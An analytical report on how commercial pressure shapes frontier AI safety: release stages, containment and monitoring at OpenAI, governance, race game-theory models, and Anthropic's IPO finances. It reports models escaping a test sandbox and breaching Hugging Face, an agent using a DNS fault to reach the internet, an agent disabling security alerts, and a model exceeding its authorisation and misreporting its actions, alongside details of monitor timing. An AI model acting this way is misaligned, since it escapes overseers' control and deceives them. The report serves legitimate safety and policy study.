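# Commercial pressure and AI safety: how executives time releases, fund red teams and monitoring, and treat staff who raise concerns

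## Who decides a release, and what safety work it involves

A small number of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, investors, staff and computer chips. Within limits set by a few recent laws, they also decide how long to test a model before selling it, how much to spend on monitoring it afterwards, and how to treat an employee who thinks the company is moving too fast. Commercial pressure here means the influence of competition, ownership and revenue on those decisions.

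People disagree about how strong commercial pressure is and whether it makes AI less safe. In a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Judging that allegation takes some knowledge of what the safety work involves and who can hold a model back.

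Most of that work depends on a safety framework, a company's written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to sell it.

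### Training

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles a model from training to public launch. The document divides the process into research, internal deployment (staff use the model) and external deployment (customers do). A model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. This is OpenAI's description of its own practice, published after an embarrassing failure in July 2026, when its models got out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

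OpenAI relies mainly on containment to prevent harm during training. The company says it can't yet count on alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) at this stage. So it trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster.

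A red team tests the barriers. UK government guidance, also circulated as *Responsible capability scaling*, describes red teaming as looking at an AI system from an adversary's perspective to learn how someone could compromise or misuse it. The adversary can be a hired expert or a program. In this case, OpenAI has groups of its own strongest models try to reach the internet or break through a boundary.

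OpenAI also monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and scored results. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, investigative agents read the full transcript, and a human responder gets an alert if the evidence may call for intervention. If the monitors find that a model has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and halts the work automatically. A central switch, the Control Room, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

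On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a fault in the DNS settings (DNS translates website names into network addresses) and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person started looking at the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the workload two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. Most of the time passed after a person had opened the alert, and a 35-second switch shortens only the last step.

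OpenAI has also replayed the recorded July activity through its newer monitoring system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but replaying a known incident is an easy test for safeguards that the company expanded in response to it.

Developers can stop a training run before an emergency occurs. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that it tracks signs of misbehaviour across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. Buhl,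 Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

### Internal deployment

Next, employees begin using the model for real work. This is also a release decision, though it gets little public attention because there's no launch. OpenAI describes it as a large change in risk. The model leaves the sandbox and can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

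Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if its visible reasoning shows when it intends to cheat. Some tests look for specific failures, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. The company also installs the same classifiers that protect the public version. These programs detect and block requests for help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons. By default, employees who use Codex must run Auto-Review, which sends actions that look risky back to them for a decision.

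This safety work doesn't catch every problem. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

The law only partly covers the period between training and launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI therefore sets its own rules for much of this period and can change them.

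### External deployment

Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, attacks the model with an automated system to test its robustness, and publishes the results in a system card. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. Staff review the alerts from internal use again to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

The decision then depends on how much risk remains. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. As a precaution, it treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as past a danger threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates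 AI models, compared company frameworks and noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Without an agreed standard, companies have to use their own judgment, which commercial pressure can influence.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She also said that a model that stays strictly within scope may give up too easily on difficult tasks, a problem GPT-6.1 Astra had less than earlier models. So the safety team was weighing the model's tendency to exceed its authorisation against its persistence, which customers pay for.

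Post-deployment monitoring means watching for misuse, harm and unintended actions once customers have the model, and responding to what turns up. OpenAI (2025) described teams that write the usage policies, monitor behaviour in production and take enforcement action. By late 2026 the company was using AI agents and human reviewers together to look for people who use its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, often by combining evidence from several accounts. Anthropic (2026) still describes on its policy page a 2024 design in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and a larger one examines whatever looks suspicious.

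### Who signs off

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, first recommends which safeguards a model needs. It may also examine the decisions at each of the stages above. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, and the group settles disagreements about whether to do so. On deployment, however, it only advises, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions.

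When OpenAI introduced this arrangement in December 2023, it said that leadership makes the decisions and the board "holds the right to reverse decisions", as quoted by ETV Bharat. That right is effective only if directors hear about a problem in time and are willing to overrule management. OpenAI has promised its full board periodic briefings on safety. Whatever the ownership and voting rules, the executives who ordinarily decide whether to release a model still answer for revenue and fundraising as well as safety.

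An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. Since February 2026 the policy has also required Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects part of Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. None of these powers allows it to block a particular release. Anthropic clarified the same month that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

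Public comparisons of the other companies give less detail about who approves a release. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the last two. It counts accountability and conditions for halting deployment among the elements that such policies share, but describes accountability as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. It also stresses that each policy is different, so other companies may not have OpenAI's chain of approval.

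Embedded evaluators are a newer check. They are outside assessors who are supposed to have nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16, 2026. METR is examining alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training.

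OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told a reporter that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported OpenAI's response that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Von Arx's complaint seems fair, since staff conversations are where an outsider would learn about a disagreement over a launch. The assessors' influence comes mainly from what they publish, and OpenAI's leadership and board still give final approval to releases.

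### Product safety, misuse and loss of control

"Safety" covers three different problems. Product safety concerns harm to the person using the model. A typical case is a lawsuit, mentioned in Business Today, over claims that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses a model to hurt others, for instance to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when a model evades its developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of loss of control, since nobody had asked for it.

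Different kinds of safety work draw on the same engineers, chips and weeks of testing, and work on one often does little for another. For example, a sandbox around a training run won't improve medical advice, and a classifier that recognises questions about pathogens won't detect an agent using somebody else's password. Monitoring helps with both misuse and loss of control, but someone still has to choose what the monitors check for first.

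The frameworks already influence which risks get attention. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Bad medical advice to one user falls far below that threshold, so it has to compete for attention under other policies. The framework does cover loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of its risk tiers for it exploratory, while the tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons are more settled. A safety manager probably finds it easier to defend a budget for a danger the company knows how to measure. Customers notice a product that harms them well before they notice a weakness in a training cluster.

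### Money, staff time and delay

Much of the money spent on safety work goes on computing. Research compute is the computing a company uses for research and development, such as training runs, rather than for serving customers, such as answering a subscriber's question to ChatGPT. OpenAI gives "considerable compute" to auditor agents, programs that act as a red team by changing tasks and settings until a model misbehaves. It could use the same chips to train something new. Monitoring also requires computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20%.

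Staff time is harder to see in the accounts. Responders read alerts, engineers rebuild research systems, and programmers outside safety teams lose minutes whenever Auto-Review returns an action for approval. Outsiders can't always tell how many people do this work, or even whether a given team exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

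Safety work also causes delays. In the September DNS incident, people had to investigate, engineers added blocks in two independent layers of the network, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In August, OpenAI had already reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. The company accepts that its new demands for evidence during training slow down releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and says they give it more confidence in moving forward safely.

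A company can shorten the delay from safety testing by paying more testers to work in parallel. Some delay remains, because certain failures appear only after long observation. How much a two-week delay harms the company also depends on what other developers do in that time, which no safety team controls.

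## The argument that competition lowers safety

Many economists and AI researchers think each company does less safety work than it would without competitors, because a delay hurts a company more when its rivals keep going. When one company cuts safety work, the others have a reason to cut theirs as well, a process known as a race to the bottom. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute.

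The argument has four premises:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Being first pays disproportionately.
3. Most of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company.
4. No company can bind its rivals to take the same care.

### The case for and against each premise

Safety work competes with capability research and customer service for the same chips, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes. But it can also improve the product, since customers will pay more for a model that does what they asked and nothing else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that safer systems tend to be worth more. They reply that the argument holds even if safety work adds some speed, as long as the next dollar spent on it adds less than the same dollar would elsewhere.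 Competition therefore threatens the safety work that doesn't pay for itself, since companies will do the rest whether or not they're racing.

Being first has several advantages. The leader can keep its methods secret, hire scarce researchers and sign up customers who then find it inconvenient to switch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add two feedback loops. Users generate data that improves a model, and the better model attracts more users. A company whose programmers have a better model also builds the next one faster.

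However, companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite research that finds late-mover advantages often outweigh the benefits of being first, and they acknowledge that a race to the bottom is less likely if that holds for AI. Choi and colleagues show that competition can even make companies launch too late. If two companies have similar technology and their own tests are imprecise, each would like the other to launch first and find out whether the technology is safe.

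This objection is stronger for launches than for training. A company can wait and copy a rival's product, but it can't use a rival's unreleased model to speed up its own research. The advantage of having such a model is growing. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So the pressure to be first is probably greater during training and internal use, where outsiders see least, than at launch.

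A car with faulty brakes can hurt pedestrians as well as its buyer, and economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. But drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and they don't generally sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. All three are weaker for AI companies. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, some harms are too diffuse to pin on one company, and the largest could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. This is a good reply to the drug example, but it also means that better laws could weaken the premise that much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders.

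Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that companies are too incautious, even after accounting for the harm a catastrophe would do to the company that caused it. With three equal companies, each considers only a third of the industry's expected loss, and none of the public's, when it decides how fast to go.

The last premise is about agreements. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men.

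Companies in other industries have coordinated on safety. American nuclear plant operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. AI companies don't have an equivalent. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Officials may refuse to give that support because of foreign rivals. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to Axios. Nobody has tested his prediction about Chinese developers with an offer that both sides could verify.

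### A worked example

An invented example shows how the premises combine. Two evenly matched companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each can test its model properly or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one skips the tests, it wins 80% of the time. The winner's model causes serious harm in 2% of cases if the company tested it and in 10% if it didn't. The harm costs each company an amount L, whichever company caused it.

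Suppose L is 50. If both companies test, each expects 50 from the prize and a loss of 1 from harm (2% of 50), which leaves 49. If only one company skips testing, it expects 80 from the prize. The chance of harm rises to 8.4% (80% of 10%, plus 20% of 2%), so its expected loss is 4.2, which leaves 75.8. The table shows one company's expected result for each combination of choices.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
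|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 49 | 15.8 |
| Company skips | 75.8 | 45 |

Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip and get 45 each, although both would prefer the 49 they'd get if they both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Each company loses only 4, but everyone else's risk of serious harm rises from 2% to 10%.

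When L is above about 469, testing becomes the best reply to a rival that tests. Above 1,875, testing is best whatever the rival does. Between those values, each company wants to test only if it is sure enough that its rival will test too. It needs to be about 92% sure if L is 500, but only about 29% sure if L is 1,000. Game theorists call this middle case a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help but can each catch a hare alone.

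The outcome in this example also depends heavily on how much testing slows a company down. With L at 50, testing would be a stable choice for both companies if being the only one to skip it raised a company's chance of winning to 52% or less, instead of 80%. Liability matters too. Suppose the law made the company that caused the harm pay for all of it, and the other company lost nothing. Testing would then be the best choice whatever the rival did once the bill exceeded about 652, roughly a third of the 1,875 needed before. However, the company would have to be able to pay, because a company worth 300 has little reason to fear a bill for 652 more than a bill for 300.

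### Trust between rivals

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of table to work out when companies will cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. A company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. The other letters are its own results: a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. In the example these are 49, 15.8, 75.8 and 45.

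From this, the paper derives five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from mutual care (a higher a), lose less when a rival doesn't take care (a higher b), gain less from cheating (a lower c), and all fare worse in a race where nobody takes care (a lower d). A fine for skipping tests, for instance, lowers both c and d. The paper recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, doing joint safety research, increasing outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

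Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which usually helps, because a company that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. But retaliation can also destroy trust. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The participants were playing a simplified game, not running AI companies, but the result suggests that a company in second or third place may be the greater concern because it has the most ground to make up.

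Fudenberg and Koh model two companies racing to develop a technology, each of which can stop permanently. The danger continues until both have stopped. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If finding out takes long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither wants to stop alone and wait for the other to notice.

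In the next version of the model, each company suspects its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the companies may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring has a drawback when trust is intermediate, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping.

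### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, where n can be more than two, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

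A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there's a disaster and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, since dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it was going to win one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

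s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity increase this probability, and a greater role for skill reduces it.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, or complete safety if x is at least k. Weaker teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is at least k.

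If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses safety s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least e, and so moves just fast enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. Otherwise, it is higher by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

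| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Frontier developers can study each other's released models but have to guess about the unreleased ones, so their situation falls between the last two rows.

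However, more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. When both enmity and μ are low, the race can also be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

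The model assumes a single race with one winner, but AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as Askell and colleagues point out. It also leaves out any chance to watch a rival and respond, which Fudenberg and Koh set out to include.

The result about knowledge need not conflict with the advice from Askell and colleagues that companies should be more open, because the two papers are about different information. A company has a reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but less of one when it learns that the rival really is doing its tests. An outside assessor could in principle confirm that the tests were done without revealing how far the rival's model has got.

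*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies with limited resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

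Companies can expect to gain from reaching AGI only when their number is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it, and why they ask for regulation, since a rule that applied to everyone would let them slow down without falling behind.

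In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of companies is below the critical number, because there's more to spend on safety, but more dangerous if it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a few developers. Promises may work better, because if one company can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down as well.

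Gan is less optimistic about what one company can do. He models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing each company puts into capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Without the rule, raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing would lower the risk only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 to do little to slow them down, because it requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

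These figures are illustrations. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. He also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing into capability research, then sets the strength of competition so that the model produces that half share. Competition therefore has a large effect in the model partly because Gan uses it to explain whatever the other factors can't.

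*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) found that fast, unsafe development can benefit everyone when the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained. In that case, very effective punishment of unsafe development can suppress useful innovation. The case for slowing down therefore needs evidence that companies are racing and evidence about how dangerous their models are.

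### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the race to the bottom "very real" but says a company can counteract it with a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market-like forces to get other companies to adopt them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and candidates choose the company partly because of it, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

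If he's right, the numbers in the worked example are too pessimistic, because a company that tests would attract better staff and more customers. But with L at 50 and a rival that doesn't test, the company's reputation would have to make up for nearly all the speed it lost before testing was the better choice. Its chance of winning would have to rise from 20% to a little over 48%.

Amodei's evidence is also mostly his own experience. He describes people who accepted jobs at Anthropic, but not candidates who chose a competitor because it paid more or launched faster. He has an interest in believing that his company makes the industry safer.

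He admits that the strategy has a serious problem. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, and that it has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy both its safety practices and its speed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company can push others to improve their safety practices without being the leader, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first place. A smaller doubt he raises is that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise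 its safety practices to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much candidates care about safety.

I find the point about copying both races hard to answer with evidence about safety practices alone.

### Telling the two races apart

Several companies now have similar safety frameworks, as a race to the top would produce. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic influenced the others, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Better evidence would be a company that adopted a safety practice soon after losing recruits or customers for lacking it, and before any law required it.

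Both claims allow for safeguards to spread when they require little sacrifice, so the useful test cases are those in which a company gives up speed, revenue or secrecy. Embedded evaluators are one such case. Anthropic promised them in September 2026 and OpenAI followed, as Amodei's theory would predict. But the evaluators' access is limited, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

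The race-to-the-bottom argument would also gain support if companies shortened their safety testing when a rival was about to release a model and lengthened it when they had a comfortable lead. A company may instead hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that its rivals will slow down if they believe the delay is a real commitment. If they use the time to catch up, one company's example isn't enough to slow them.

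It is hard to measure whether Anthropic has sped up its rivals more than it has made them safer, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it. Internal records, such as a message explaining why a company adopted a safeguard or cut a test short, would be better evidence than similar safety policies at two companies.

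## What executives and owners gain from speed

An executive may launch a model early in the hope of becoming richer or better known, to bring the company more revenue, capital and staff, or out of a belief that a less careful developer will take the lead if the company waits. These motives can lead to the same launch date, but they call for different remedies. New pay rules would mostly affect personal gain, and liability law would change what the company earns by hurrying. An executive who fears a careless rival may slow down only after seeing proof that the rival is careful.

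Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most detailed public source on these motives. American companies file this document before they first sell shares to the public. It contains a prospectus that describes their finances, ownership and risks to investors. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and later added its third-quarter results.

The filing's figures are more useful than its warnings for judging motives. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that managers will act on it.

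### New models and revenue

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on whether it can keep developing the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. The first-half total of $16.3 billion implies that revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's, though it mentions that some people blame the season.

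Customers can cut their usage whenever they like, so they can move quickly when a competitor offers a better model. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so losing one would noticeably reduce its income.

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that's right, the company has a reason to hurry well before a launch.

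Most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with at least $5.9 billion going to these uses and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic also says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so safety work has to compete for scarce chips.

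The filing discusses the tension between safety and sales. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to decide when it has tested a model enough to launch it and can't guarantee that the rest of the industry will adopt similar safety measures. An investor could conclude that Anthropic may pay for tests that its rivals skip. The company also acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News.

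Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also infers from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone, except by accepting embedded evaluators, and expects any other slowdown to cover the whole industry. But a company selling shares has a reason to sound ordinary, whatever its executives believe.

### Bills that arrive regardless

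At September 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to the total of purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing. Earlier press totals were lower because journalists used drafts or added up selected contracts, and the first public version of the filing left the total blank. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a slightly higher total, $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030.

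Anthropic can't cancel much of this spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which the company put its commitments at $518 billion or more and said that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. The main items, which add up to about 80% of the total, were $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. The same percentage may not apply to the later $895.4 billion.

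Other contracts are more flexible. The draft said that deals with Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, were worth up to $84.5 billion and could largely be cancelled with 90 days' notice. By October their maximum value had grown to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

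If half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, Anthropic must pay an average of roughly $106 billion a year until then. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, 2026), and its management says revenue must grow rapidly to cover the commitments. An executive who delays a model still has to pay for the computing, although the company can use the chips for research or for serving older models.

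### Pay and shares

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, received $16.41 million. Their salaries were about $654,000 each, and shares and options made up most of the rest. In 2026 the board granted senior executives further awards, which they receive only if they stay at the company and the registration for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, takes effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026) names the IPO as the performance condition, so this part of their pay depends on the listing rather than on any measure of safety.

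The Amodeis' 2025 awards had a similar condition, since they could not vest without the IPO. According to Financial Express' second *Anthropic IPO* article (2026), each of them received 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares earned over time. Anthropic valued each grant at $9.26 million, but at the IPO price it was worth about $143 million. Before the listing, the Amodeis therefore had a personal reason to avoid anything that might stop it, whether a delayed model that disappointed investors or a rushed one that caused a scandal.

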